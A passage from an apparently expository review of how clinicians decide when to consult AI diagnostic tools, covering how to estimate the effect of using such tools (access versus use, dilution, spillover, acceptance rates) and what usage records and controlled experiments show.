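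*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of both access and use in an experiment outside medicine. It studied 5,940 recently hired customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. About half, chosen at random, got an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send the draft, edit it or ignore it. They used it in 21.5 percent of chats, or 28.7 percent if each agent's working day counts equally. Access raised the average customer rating by 0.042 on a five-point scale. The estimated effect of use was 0.184, roughly four times as large, which is about what the formula predicts for these usage rates.

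### What the division assumes

Dividing the effect of access by the usage rate is valid only if researchers assigned access at random. If keen clinicians got the tool first, the difference between the groups includes any other differences between keen clinicians and the rest, and the division magnifies that error. For example, if the keen clinicians were already 3 points more accurate and the usage rate was 30%, a 7.5-point effect of access would look like 10.5 points, and the estimated effect of use would be 35 points instead of 25.

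The other main assumption, which statisticians call the exclusion restriction, is that access makes no difference in cases where the clinician does not open the tool. Imbens and Angrist point out that randomisation does not guarantee this, and *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes it as a strong assumption that researchers must defend case by case. *Sensitivity analysis for principal ignorability violation* (2023) notes that it can fail through compensating behaviour or the psychological effects of being assigned to one group rather than the other. For example, a doctor who knows that her colleagues have the AI and she does not might take more care than usual or ask for more second opinions.

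Ni and colleagues tested the exclusion restriction on the 17.9 percent of agents who had the assistant but never used it, and found no significant effect on the key outcomes. This supports the assumption for those agents, but it is less informative about the much larger group whose use of the assistant in some chats may have affected how they handled the rest. The experiment defined "use" as sending the AI's text, with or without edits. An agent who read the draft, learned from it and wrote her own reply was therefore counted as a non-user, although in medical terms she had consulted the tool without following it. The exclusion restriction is harder to believe when a study counts only followed advice as use, because the advice can also affect cases recorded as non-use.

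Clinicians in the control group may also use a similar tool, such as a chatbot on their phones. The measured effect of access should then be divided by the difference in usage between the two groups. If the control group gets equivalent help in 10 of the 30 cases where its clinicians are unsure, the measured effect falls to 5 points. Dividing by 0.30 gives about 17, which is too low, while dividing by the difference of 0.20 gives 25 again. This method also requires that access never makes a clinician less likely to use such help, which is automatically true if the control group has none.

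Even when every assumption holds, the 25-point gain applies only to the cases in which access led the clinician to open the tool. Compulsory use would raise her overall accuracy by only 4 points, because following the AI in the 70 unopened cases would lower her accuracy in those cases by 5 points. The trial could not have shown this, because nobody in either group used the tool for those cases. *Interpretational errors with instrumental variables* (2025) explains that estimating an average effect for everyone requires further assumptions about how much the effect varies. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a trial that offered patients a chatbot, and it accordingly limits its estimate to patients who use the chatbot when offered. For those patients, using it lowered the chance that a visit ended in a prescription by 27 percentage points.

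The effect of use isn't a fixed property of the software either, because it depends on which cases clinicians choose. Suppose a training campaign persuades the clinician to open the tool for 20 of her sure cases as well. Her usage rate rises from 30 to 50 percent, which a manager tracking only that rate would consider a success, but the effect of access falls from 7.5 to 6.5 points and the effect of use falls from 25 to 13.

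### Dilution and the number of cases

The fall from 25 points to 7.5 is an example of dilution, in which the average effect shrinks because many cases in the group with access never involved the tool. Adams, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The distillation method*, describe dilution in trials of new ways to deliver health care, such as one in which a US health system assigned 404 patients to an intensive case management programme and only 261 enrolled. They warn that a diluted result can lead a health system to discard a programme that works for some patients. Comparing only the enrolled patients with the whole control group does not solve the problem, because it brings back the selection that randomisation removed.

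The diluted effect correctly describes what the hospital in the example would gain by buying the tool, which is 7.5 points. But a smaller effect is harder to tell apart from chance. The random error in a trial's result shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many. An effect of 7.5 points is 3.3 times smaller than one of 25. To detect it as reliably, a trial needs random error that is also 3.3 times smaller, which takes 3.3², or about 11, times as many cases.

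The economist David McKenzie calls this the inverse-square rule. According to his *Power Calculations 101* for the World Bank, a trial needs 4 times as many participants when half of those offered a programme take it up as when all do, and 100 times as many at Ames's usage rate of one in ten.

The figure of 11 would be right only if outcomes varied equally in both trials, but they vary slightly less when most diagnoses are right. The usual sample-size formula, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and every case treated as independent, gives about 47 cases per group for a trial restricted to cases where the clinician is unsure. A trial covering all cases would need about 357 per group, or about 8 times as many. The difference in the number of patients seen is smaller, because a clinician has to see about 157 patients to find 47 she is unsure about.

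The rule assumes that additional uses of the tool would help as much as the existing ones. In this example they would do harm, so making clinicians use the tool more would not solve the problem. With compulsory use, the effect would be 4 points, and a trial would need nearly 1,400 cases per group to detect it. McKenzie discusses such differences in benefit in the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*. In one of his calculations, a trial has a 99.7 percent chance of detecting an effect if everyone takes part. With half taking part, the chance falls to 64.7 percent if participation is unrelated to benefit, but only to 90.4 percent if the half who benefit most take part. If a programme harms some people and they tend to stay away, lower participation can even make its effect easier to detect. Selective use therefore dilutes the result less when clinicians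 are good at picking the cases where the AI would help.

Converting the effect of access into the effect of use does not restore the lost precision, because the division increases the margin of error by the same factor as the effect. If a trial finds an effect of access of 7.5 points, give or take 6, the effect of use is 25 points, give or take 20. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* notes that researchers often cannot recover the lost power in the analysis without making assumptions they cannot verify.

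### Spillover

Spillover occurs when using the tool in some cases changes how clinicians handle others without it. A clinician may learn from the AI to recognise a rash, and then recognise it unaided in the next patient. She may also get out of the habit of working through a differential diagnosis, or spend so long with the tool on one patient that she has to rush the next. In all these examples the tool affects cases in which it wasn't opened, so the simple formula, which assumes no such effect, fails.

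*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) suggests how large this learning effect could be. In its cancer diagnosis experiment, people who had trained with AI were later right in 71.0 percent of cases without it, against 67.8 percent for people who had trained alone. Suppose the clinician improves by the same 3.2 points in the 70 cases where she leaves the tool closed. The effect of access becomes 7.5 + 0.70 × 3.2, or about 9.7 points. Dividing by 0.30 now gives more than 32 points for the effect of use, although the tool still adds only 25 in the cases where she opens it.

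Harmful spillover makes the division understate the tool's benefit in the cases where she opens it. If she becomes careless and loses 3 points in the unopened cases, the effect of access is 5.4 points and the division gives 18. If she loses nearly 11 points, the effect of access is zero and so is the result of the division, even though the tool helps in the cases where she opens it.

The effect of access is still correct in these examples, because it includes the spillover, as a hospital would want. It is no longer correct if researchers randomise patients instead of clinicians, so that one clinician sees some patients with access and others without. *Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials* lists the standard assumption that no one's outcome depends on what other people were assigned to. A clinician who learns from the tool violates this assumption, because her control patients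 benefit too. If her unaided accuracy rises by 3.2 points in all cases, she is right for 90.7 percent of patients with access and 84.2 percent of those without. The trial would report a gain of 6.5 points, although giving her the tool raised her accuracy by 9.7 points, from 81 to 90.7 percent.

### Averages and ratings taken from uses

An average over uses weights each clinician by how often she opens the tool. Suppose the clinician who opens it only when unsure has a colleague like Bell, who has the same skill and number of patients but opens the tool and follows it every time. The selective clinician uses it 30 times with an average effect of 25 points, and Bell uses it 100 times with an average effect of 4. The average effect per use is 8.8 points, while the average of the two clinicians' effects is 14.5. The first figure correctly describes a typical use of the tool, but it is a poor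 estimate of the tool's effect for the selective clinician because more than three quarters of the uses are Bell's.

The Alibaba experiment suggests that this matters in practice. Agents in the bottom fifth by earlier customer ratings used the assistant in 39.3 percent of their chats, compared with 18.3 percent for those in the top fifth. Using it raised ratings in the bottom group and lowered them in the top group, so a per-use average gives the group that gained about twice as much weight as the group that lost. The sizes of these effects are doubtful, because together they imply an overall gain well above the 0.042 that Ni and colleagues report for all agents.

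Acceptance rates, which show how often users follow the advice, don't measure whether the advice helps. The clinician in the example follows the AI every time she opens it, so her acceptance rate is 100 percent whether she opens it only for cases she is unsure about, where it adds 25 points, or only for cases she is sure about, where it subtracts 5.

The log may also count any match between her final diagnosis and the AI's as acceptance. In the yes-or-no version of the example, the AI agrees with her first answer in 78 percent of the cases she is sure about. If she opened the AI only for those cases and never changed her answer, her recorded acceptance rate would be 78 percent.

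Acceptance of AI advice is a good sign only if the advice is good. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for measuring acceptance regardless of the quality of the advice. In the complex cases it examined of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the AI tended to make worse decisions than the physicians, so more acceptance would not have indicated a benefit. The study also found signs that advice can shift physicians' reasoning even when they do not simply adopt it, so a rejected recommendation may still have influenced the treatment.

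Selection distorts satisfaction scores over time. Suppose ten clinicians try a tool that asks for a rating after each use. Seven find it useless and stop opening it within a week, while the other three like it and continue. By the second month, almost all the ratings come from those three, so the average score has risen even though most of the clinicians have stopped using the tool and the software hasn't changed. Asking about every case would remove this distortion, but satisfaction can still differ from results. At Alibaba, access to the assistant raised customers' ratings but had no significant effect on how many came back with the same problem within three days.

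### The measures side by side

The table shows the result of treating each measure as the effect of use, meaning the tool's effect in the cases where the clinician consults it. All figures are for the well-calibrated clinician, without spillover. The true effect of use is +25 points if she consults the tool only when unsure, −5 points if she consults it only when sure, and +4 points if she always consults it.

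| Measure | Question it answers | Only when unsure | Only when sure | Always | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used-versus-unused comparison | Did cases with the tool turn out better than cases without it? | Too low, wrong sign (−5) | Too high, wrong sign (+25) | No unused cases | No used cases |
| Effect of access | What changes over all cases when clinicians have the tool? | Too small (+7.5) | Too small a loss (−3.5) | Correct (+4) | Zero, whatever the tool could do |
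| Complier estimate | What does the tool change where access leads to its use? | Correct (+25) | Correct (−5) | Correct (+4) | Cannot be calculated |
| Effect of compulsory use, with following | What would change if clinicians used the tool for everyone? | Too low (+4) | Too high, wrong sign (+4) | Correct (+4) | No actual use to compare (+4) |
| Acceptance rate | How often do clinicians follow the advice they read? | 100%, tool helps | 100%, tool harms | 100%, tool helps slightly | No data |

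## What clinicians report and what usage records show

The direction of case-selection bias depends on whether clinicians use a tool mainly for hard cases or easy ones. Clinicians' own reports and usage records both suggest that many consult AI less when they feel sure. But when in doubt, some ask a colleague instead, and sometimes clinicians avoid a tool more because it is slow than because they feel confident.

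### Asking the AI, asking a colleague or waiting

The German general practice trainees in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* often used language models for ambiguous cases, but nine of the 17 also used them to check a view they had already formed. One explained that a hospital doctor would call a senior colleague for this, while a general practitioner works alone. Six still took uncertain cases to colleagues or trainers, so trainees differ in where they turn when unsure. Nine also said they relied on their own medical knowledge to judge the AI's answers, which gives them a reason to ask mainly about things they already understand.

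Wiratchawa, Wanna and colleagues (2025), in *AISIM*, interviewed 11 doctors, from general practitioners to specialist radiologists, who had tested software that suggests a diagnosis from ultrasound images of the bile ducts. Only one said they did not consult the AI when already confident. According to the table, nine consulted it for only some images, five because an image was unclear and four to compare its answer with their own. According to the accompanying text, however, the doctors used the AI for almost all images. The interviews are useful for learning what reasons doctors have, but not for estimating how often each reason applies.

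For *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore where software analyses every chest X-ray. If it rates an X-ray normal, the doctor can act at once, and a radiologist's report follows by the next day. If it rates the X-ray abnormal, a radiologist reports on it the same day. Doctors can override either route. Those who felt confident reading X-rays valued the AI because it let them treat patients or send them home sooner, while those who felt less confident preferred to wait for the radiologist. This is closer to the reverse of using AI when unsure. One of the less confident doctors worried about the legal consequences if her own reading and the AI's output were both wrong.

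The threshold model cannot produce this pattern, because it assumes that the clinician must choose between her own answer and the AI's. These doctors could also wait for an expert. In an earlier validation, the software flagged 93.2 percent of abnormal X-rays and correctly passed 71.7 percent of normal ones. Suppose a doctor is 90 percent sure that an X-ray is normal and the software agrees. If its errors are unrelated to hers, she can be 99 percent sure. A colleague who started at 60 percent can be 94 percent sure. If both want to be 98 percent sure before sending a patient home, only the first doctor can do so without waiting for an expert, even though the AI raised her colleague's confidence more.

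The software displayed its output with every X-ray, so all the Singapore doctors could see it, but they differed in whether they relied on it. If doctors had to open the tool themselves, the same reasoning might lead the less confident ones not to open it.

### Delays and disagreements

Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, surveyed 56 staff at two Danish emergency departments about software that marks fractures on X-rays. The marked copy comes after the ordinary images, so staff see it only if they scroll to the end. Thirty-eight of the staff assessed X-rays every day, but only 17 used the software every day.

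Asked why they sometimes didn't use the AI tool, 21 staff mentioned delays, 14 mentioned distrust and only five said they were already confident. The result took eight minutes to appear on average and sometimes as long as 23 minutes. Anyone who already had the X-ray open had to close and reopen it to see the result. In the threshold model, the wait and the need to reopen the image raise *k*, the burden of consulting the tool. Staff who open X-rays as soon as the images arrive are the most likely to miss the result, however unsure they are.

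When the software marked a fracture, 54 of the 56 felt more confident in their assessment, but when it found none, only 32 felt more confident in ruling one out. This surprised Jul and colleagues, because developers usually design such software to miss few fractures even if it raises more false alarms, so its negative results should be more trustworthy than its positive ones. This difference in confidence might lead staff to consult the software more often when they suspect a fracture than when they expect a normal X-ray. The survey could not test this, because the hospital did not log use for individual patients.

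The missing log also makes the hospital's results hard to interpret. An orthopaedic doctor and an imaging specialist review emergency X-rays and patient notes after the visit. They changed the treatment plan for 7.7 percent of patients in the February before the software arrived, 8.4 percent a year later, when it ran for part of the day, and 8.5 percent once it ran 24 hours a day. The software may have prevented few errors, or staff may seldom have looked at it when it mattered.

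Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, asked 61 UK consultant cardiologists how sure they would need to be of their own diagnosis to disregard an AI that contradicted it. The average answer was 69 percent if they had diagnosed coronary artery disease and the AI had not, and 65 percent if the AI had diagnosed it and they had not.

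The 69 and 65 percent are better understood as the confidence at which a disagreement no longer prompts cardiologists to check further than as thresholds for following the AI. Faced with a disagreement, the cardiologists most often said they would order more tests, and many would ask for a second opinion or go back through the patient's records. The figures don't show when cardiologists would consult the AI, because in both scenarios they have already seen its answer.

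Cardiologists who trusted AI more wanted to be more certain of their own judgment before overruling it. In the first scenario, each additional point on a five-point scale of confidence in AI was associated with requiring almost 8 percentage points more certainty. In the second, the association was weaker and could be due to chance. The threshold model predicts this pattern, although Mahdavi and colleagues call it paradoxical.

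### Confidence and use in prostate scans

In *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had nine doctors, a mix of senior radiologists, general radiologists and urologists, each read the same 250 archived prostate scans. For each scan, they recorded the doctor's confidence, rated from 1 to 5, and whether the doctor then chose to open the AI's result in separate software.

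They opened it in 91.13 percent of the 2,250 readings, and less often the more confident they were. The correlation was −0.64, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. In the readings where they left the AI closed, their average confidence was 4.7 out of 5. Two other radiologists had graded how visible the lesions were:

| Visibility of the lesion | Readings in which the doctor opened the AI |
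|---|---|
| Low | 97.2% |
| Moderate | 93.6% |
| High | 86.4% |

(The paper also gives the total as 2,163 readings, which would be 96.1 percent. That is probably a misprint. It contradicts the paper's figure of 8.87 percent for readings without the AI, and it could be true only if at least 70 percent of the readings were of hard-to-see lesions.)

These doctors showed the same pattern as Ames, but in a much milder form. She opens her tool for one patient in ten, while they opened theirs for about six in seven of even the most visible lesions. Opening it took them little effort. When the hospital later introduced the software, switching to it from the usual image system took 2.7 seconds on average. The doctors also had no patients waiting for these results, and they knew they were in a study. Their usage rate is therefore weak evidence of how often doctors would open the AI on a busy day. The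 later rollout doesn't provide that evidence either, because the hospital's system sent every scan to the AI automatically.

Senior radiologists left the AI closed more often than the other doctors did, and they also gained least from it. Wu and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a doctor rates a randomly chosen patient with significant cancer as more suspicious than one without. With the AI, the AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.85 for general radiologists and from 0.74 to 0.84 for urologists. For senior radiologists, it rose from 0.89 to 0.90, which could be chance. This pattern fits the threshold model, but the figures are averages over all their cases. Judging whether the doctors skipped the AI wisely would require knowing how often they were right in the roughly 200 readings where they left it closed.

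### Five years of pulmonary embolism alerts

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists during routine work at a large academic health system. In 2019, the system began introducing software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs, and the study covers scans from before and after its arrival. When the software finds a clot, it shows an orange alert on the radiologist's screen with a preview of the suspicious area. The records show whether the radiologist moved the pointer over the alert, which the study calls engagement.

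Hovering is a poor measure of whether a radiologist consulted the AI. The orange alert already shows the AI's conclusion, so a radiologist who sees the alert but doesn't hover has still seen its output. Hover records come closer to measuring whether she examined the evidence behind that conclusion.

The study divided radiologists into quarters by how often they hovered over positive alerts before signing their reports:

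| Quarter of radiologists | Alerts they hovered over | AI-flagged clots they also diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 8% | 81% |
| Second | 18% | 88% |
| Third | 26% | 91% |
| Highest | 45% | 81% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists in the lowest quarter bypass the alerts and rely on their own judgement, while those in the highest quarter examine the evidence and find reasons to reject it. The causation could also run the other way, because a radiologist who already doubts an alert has more reason to inspect it. The records do not include the radiologists' confidence, so they cannot show whether anyone hovered mainly when unsure.

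Radiologists rejected about 30 percent of alerts in the first year and 12 percent by the second, after which the rate was roughly stable. The drop could mean that they learned how accurate the software was, or that they stopped checking it as carefully. Large differences between radiologists remained. A radiologist more sceptical than 95 percent of colleagues rejected about 65 percent of alerts at the start, 30 percent by year two and 50 percent by year five. Years of experience made no clear difference, unlike in the prostate study. These figures show how radiologists differed in following the AI, but the study reports hovering only as an average for each radiologist.

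Some of that lasting difference is probably chance, because each radiologist saw few alerts. The median radiologist read 5.4 scans a month, and the software flagged about 11 percent of scans, which makes roughly seven alerts a year. Even if every radiologist had the same 12 percent chance of rejecting an alert, about four in ten would reject none of their seven, and about four in a hundred would reject three or more. Rejection rates would vary even more among those who read fewer scans. The fifth year also mostly involves different people from the first, because the average radiologist was in the data for only 1.7 years.

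### Questions without the cases behind them

The largest usage record comes from OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' medical questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 *JAMA* study of the platform. The study covered 270 million queries that 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners sent between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. About 52 percent of queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and 13.9 percent concerned diagnosis.

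*When the answer will be there* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that between 35 and 88 percent of clinicians' questions fell outside their own field, depending on the specialty, with the highest share in emergency medicine. This may be evidence that clinicians ask when they are unsure, but query logs contain only the cases in which somebody asked. Emergency doctors regularly see patients with heart, lung and bone problems, so many of their questions would fall outside emergency medicine even if they chose patients to ask about at random.

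Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients and asks about 100 of them, once each. Sixty of her questions are about problems outside her field. What this says about her habits depends on how many such patients she saw:

| Patients with problems outside her field | Share of them she asks about | Share of her other patients she asks about |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30% | 5% |
| 600 | 10% | 10% |
| 900 | 7% | 40% |

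The query log is the same in all three rows, but in the first the clinician is six times as likely to ask about a patient outside her field as about one within it, and in the last she is one sixth as likely.

The study compares users with the physician workforce, but it has no comparison group of cases in which physicians did not consult the platform. Physicians within ten years of graduation used the platform about two and a half times as much as their share of the workforce would predict. They may be less sure of themselves or more comfortable with the software. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a record of the patients each doctor did not ask about. The Kenyan records that Obong'o and colleagues analysed are more useful for this because they include visits at which nobody opened AI Consult.

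*OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language blog post about the study, adds that 90 percent of users returned from one month to the next. It also notes that three of the study's authors work for the company and that the study did not measure whether the answers were accurate or what happened to patients. High return rates show that clinicians find the platform worth using, but not that they bring it the right questions.

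### Where statements and records agree

Some doctors say they skip AI when they feel sure, and the prostate study recorded doctors doing so. Confidence was strongly related to use in that study, but only five people in the Danish survey gave it as a reason for not using the fracture software. The settings probably explain much of this difference. Danish staff might wait eight minutes for a result, and a long enough delay stops people from using a tool whether they are sure or not. When the result takes only seconds, an unsure doctor has less reason not to look. People may also remember an annoying delay better than the many times they felt sure and never thought of the tool.

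What clinicians say they ask AI seems to differ from what usage records show. The German trainees most often mentioned using AI for possible diagnoses, while diagnosis made up only about one in seven OpenEvidence queries. The two groups work in different countries and mostly use different tools. The measures also differ, because the interview results are based on how many people mention a use, while the log results are based on the number of queries. For example, a trainee who remembers asking about one puzzling diagnosis last week may have asked about drug doses ten times.

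The ultrasound study allows a more direct comparison because the same 11 doctors were interviewed and tested. Asked what they did when the AI disagreed with them, four said they mostly trusted their own judgement and seven said they looked at the image again. But when the AI's top suggestion was wrong, the doctors' odds of giving that answer were almost four times as high when they could see the suggestion as when they couldn't. Wiratchawa and colleagues found no clear sign that more experienced doctors were less affected. The interviews and the test don't strictly contradict each other, since a doctor can look again and still get the answer wrong. But they suggest that doctors may underestimate how much the AI sways them, so their own accounts are weak evidence of whether they follow its suggestions.

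### Whether clinicians know when they need help

Consulting a tool only when unsure works well if clinicians tend to feel unsure when they are likely to be wrong. Hunton and colleagues write that past work has shown clinicians to be generally accurate at identifying problems at or beyond the limits of their expertise, but in the same sentence they call the decision to consult an outside source poorly understood. Their only source for the claim of accuracy is *Knowing when to look it up*, a 2007 paper by Eva and Regehr that proposes a new way to think about self-assessment. It appeared 15 years before ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether clinicians know when to consult a language model.

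They also write that clinicians are likely to turn to AI for complex or unfamiliar problems, where self-monitoring is least reliable. This claim seems to suggest the opposite, but it is no better supported. In one place they cite a 2019 paper on how clinicians experience uncertainty. In another they cite a comparison of AI models on medical benchmarks, which looks like a mistake.

Both claims could be true, because deciding when to consult the tool is different from deciding when to follow its advice. A doctor may correctly recognise that she doesn't know enough to diagnose a rash, which is a good reason to consult the tool. But the same lack of knowledge makes it hard for her to tell whether its answer is right. The German trainees described this problem when they said that spotting the AI's errors takes knowledge of one's own.

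Usage records from the prostate study show that doctors opened the AI more often for lesions that other radiologists had graded as hard to see, which suggests that their doubts had some basis in the scans. However, the grades measure how visible a lesion is, not whether a particular doctor misjudged it. A doctor who saw a cancer clearly but confidently took it for something harmless would leave the same usage record as if she had been right.

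## Controlled experiments on confidence and benefit

In an experiment, researchers can decide which cases come with AI advice and show it whether or not the clinician wants it. They can then measure the tool's effect in cases where the clinician felt sure and would not have asked for advice, an effect that usage records cannot show. These experiments show how clinicians respond to advice put in front of them. But because clinicians do not choose when to ask, the experiments cannot show which cases they would have opened the tool for, or whether they treat advice they asked for differently.

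### Chest X-rays with and without AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read archived chest X-rays from 324 patients. For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. In different experimental conditions, they saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

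The experiment had three versions. In the first, 159 radiologists read X-rays of different patients under each of the four conditions. In the second, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read X-rays of the same 60 patients under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray. In the third, 35 radiologists read X-rays of 50 patients without AI and then again with it. Only the second and third versions show how the same radiologist judged the same X-ray with and without the AI.

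Many of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average judgement of five chest specialists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but showing them its output did not improve their accuracy on average. With only the X-ray, their probabilities were 22.6 percentage points away from the correct answer. Adding the AI changed this gap by 0.3 points, which could be chance, while adding the clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points. Seeing the AI's output moved the radiologists' probabilities about 18 percent closer to its own, so they had not ignored it.

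The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. The AI helped when the radiologist's unaided probability was in the middle of the scale, indicating uncertainty, and did harm when the radiologist was confident that a finding was absent. It also helped when its own output was close to zero, a confident prediction of absence, and did harm when its output was in the middle. If a study had let the same radiologists choose when to open the same software, and they had opened it mainly when unsure, it might therefore have found a clear benefit.

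### How firm the confidence result is

Part of the difference between sure and unsure readings may be an artefact. The researchers use the same unaided probability to classify a reading as "sure" or "unsure" and as the baseline for measuring the AI's effect, and these probabilities vary somewhat by chance.

Regression to the mean can produce the same pattern as an AI that helps only when a radiologist is unsure. Suppose a radiologist reads X-rays of healthy patients, and her estimates of the chance of disease vary at random between 10 and 30 percent, with an average of 20. If she rereads them all without AI, the ones she first put at 10 percent will average 20, so she will seem to have got worse where she was sure. The ones she first put at 30 percent will also average 20, so she will seem to have improved where she was less sure.

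Agarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the definition of the correct answer and when they recalibrated the radiologists' probabilities, but neither check removes this problem. It is unclear how much of the pattern the problem explains. Splitting cases by the AI's own output avoids the problem, because that output is the same each time a radiologist reads the X-ray. The evidence that an intermediate AI output does harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI harms radiologists who feel sure.

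### Why more information can make a radiologist worse

Someone who combined the AI's output correctly with her own reading could not do worse on average for having seen it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore estimated how the radiologists actually combined the two. They worked in log odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

log odds with AI = 0.88 × log odds without AI + 0.26 × strength of the AI's evidence

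An ideal reader would give both terms a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the AI only about a quarter of that weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. By itself, this would make the AI less useful but never harmful, because a radiologist who adjusts an assessment too little in the right direction still does better than one who doesn't adjust it at all.

The harm comes from a second error, which is that the radiologists treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow, decides it is harmless and puts the chance of disease at 10 percent. The AI then gives an output that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. By the formula, she raises her estimate to about 17 percent. If the AI's output was based on the same shadow, it added almost no new information,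 and her estimate should have stayed near 10 percent.

For this estimate, the researchers used other radiologists' readings of the same X-rays to correct for chance variation in the unaided probabilities. The model also reproduces the harm from middling AI outputs, which a model with only automation neglect does not.

Agarwal and colleagues then looked for the best way to assign each X-ray based on the AI's output. The best policy gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, and few to a radiologist with AI. For detecting cloudy areas in the lungs, it had radiologists read about half the cases, mostly without AI, when a missed finding was treated as very harmful. The policy depends on the AI's confidence, which a clinician does not yet know when deciding whether to open a tool.

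### Better-calibrated radiologists

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the data on the same 227 radiologists to examine who gained most from AI. He covered 15 findings instead of two and scored each answer as right or wrong. On this measure, accuracy rose slightly with AI, from 90.1 to 90.6 percent.

Martin measured calibration as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and her accuracy when she read without AI. To limit regression to the mean, he calculated her calibration and accuracy for each patient from her readings of other patients. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 percentage points more from the AI. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.69 points more.

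On its own, however, calibration was unrelated to the gain. The results are consistent only if the better-calibrated radiologists were mostly also the more accurate ones, with a correlation of roughly 0.7, calculated from Martin's coefficients. Their calibration helped them use the AI, but their accuracy left less for it to improve. A hospital should therefore not expect a larger gain from giving the AI only to its best-calibrated radiologists than from giving it to everyone.

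The link with calibration is also fragile. It is strongest among the 35 radiologists who read every X-ray without AI and then again with it, so the effect of the AI is mixed with the effect of a second look. Without them, the estimate falls to 0.39 points and could be due to chance. The result could also be due to chance under an alternative measure of calibration, which compares stated probabilities with how often the findings were present. Martin's main measure is an average, so a radiologist who is overconfident about faint shadows and underconfident about obvious ones can score as perfectly calibrated but would still choose badly which cases to open the tool for.

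### The same evidence under two labels

The threshold model assumes that a clinician's view of the AI's accuracy determines what its advice is worth to her. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) tested whether the source of advice matters when the stated accuracy is the same. The study gave 372 Danish primary care physicians six invented patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of a bacterial infection, saw a positive or negative result, and then estimated the chance again.

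About half of the physicians, chosen at random, received a result from a dipstick, a familiar urine test. The rest received one from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical history. The researchers told both groups that the result would be positive for 80 percent of infected patients and negative for 60 percent of uninfected ones.

The dipstick moved the physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and the AI moved them by 41 percent less. Much of the difference came from physicians who barely reacted. Huang and colleagues classed physicians as non-adopters if their estimates moved by less than three points for at least four of the six patients. By this definition, 34.1 percent of physicians were non-adopters of the AI, and 6.7 percent were non-adopters of the dipstick.

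National records linked to the physicians' clinics show few differences between adopters and non-adopters. Adopters worked in clinics that held more email and video consultations, held fewer telephone consultations and used microscopes more. The two groups did not differ clearly in age, sex, familiarity with generative AI, antibiotic prescribing rates or avoidable hospital admissions. On these measures, ignoring the AI was not a sign of being a worse doctor. But the non-adopters were only a third of one arm, and many of the records describe whole clinics, so the comparison could have missed smaller differences.

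In their own words, non-adopters tended to mention distrust of the tool or not knowing how it reached its answer. Nobody mentioned legal liability. Denmark compensates patients for medical injuries without assigning blame to individual doctors, so the legal motives in Dai and Singh's model probably explain little here.

The physicians also had trouble interpreting a negative AI result. Given the stated error rates, a physician who starts at a 50 percent probability should move to 67 percent after a positive result and to 25 percent after a negative one. With the dipstick, physicians moved by about the right amount in both directions. With the AI, the estimated weights imply that they moved to about 65 and 35 percent, as if both results were equally informative. This carried over to treatment decisions, where physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after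 a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

Some of the caution could be a correct adjustment for overlapping evidence, though a second part of the experiment makes this less likely. The AI used the patient's history, part of which the physician had already taken into account, while the dipstick was new physical evidence, so a physician who allowed for the overlap would be right to move less in response to the AI. In the second part, physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result together, and the researchers told some of them that the AI had already used the dipstick. Those physicians should have moved 7.3 points less than the others, but they moved by almost the same amount. Like the radiologists, they seem to have counted the same evidence twice.

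The experiment can't show whether non-adopters made worse decisions, because the invented patients had no true diagnosis. The non-adopters did consult the AI, since its result was on their screen, but they didn't follow it. If the tool had been optional, they would have had little reason to open it, and their distrust would have looked like confidence in a usage log.

### When the AI is silent

Automation bias, the tendency to accept wrong advice from a machine, is the main harm of showing AI advice to clinicians who would have been right without it. Jabbour and colleagues measured this bias in an experiment with 259 clinicians and also tested a remedy, withholding advice that is likely to mislead.

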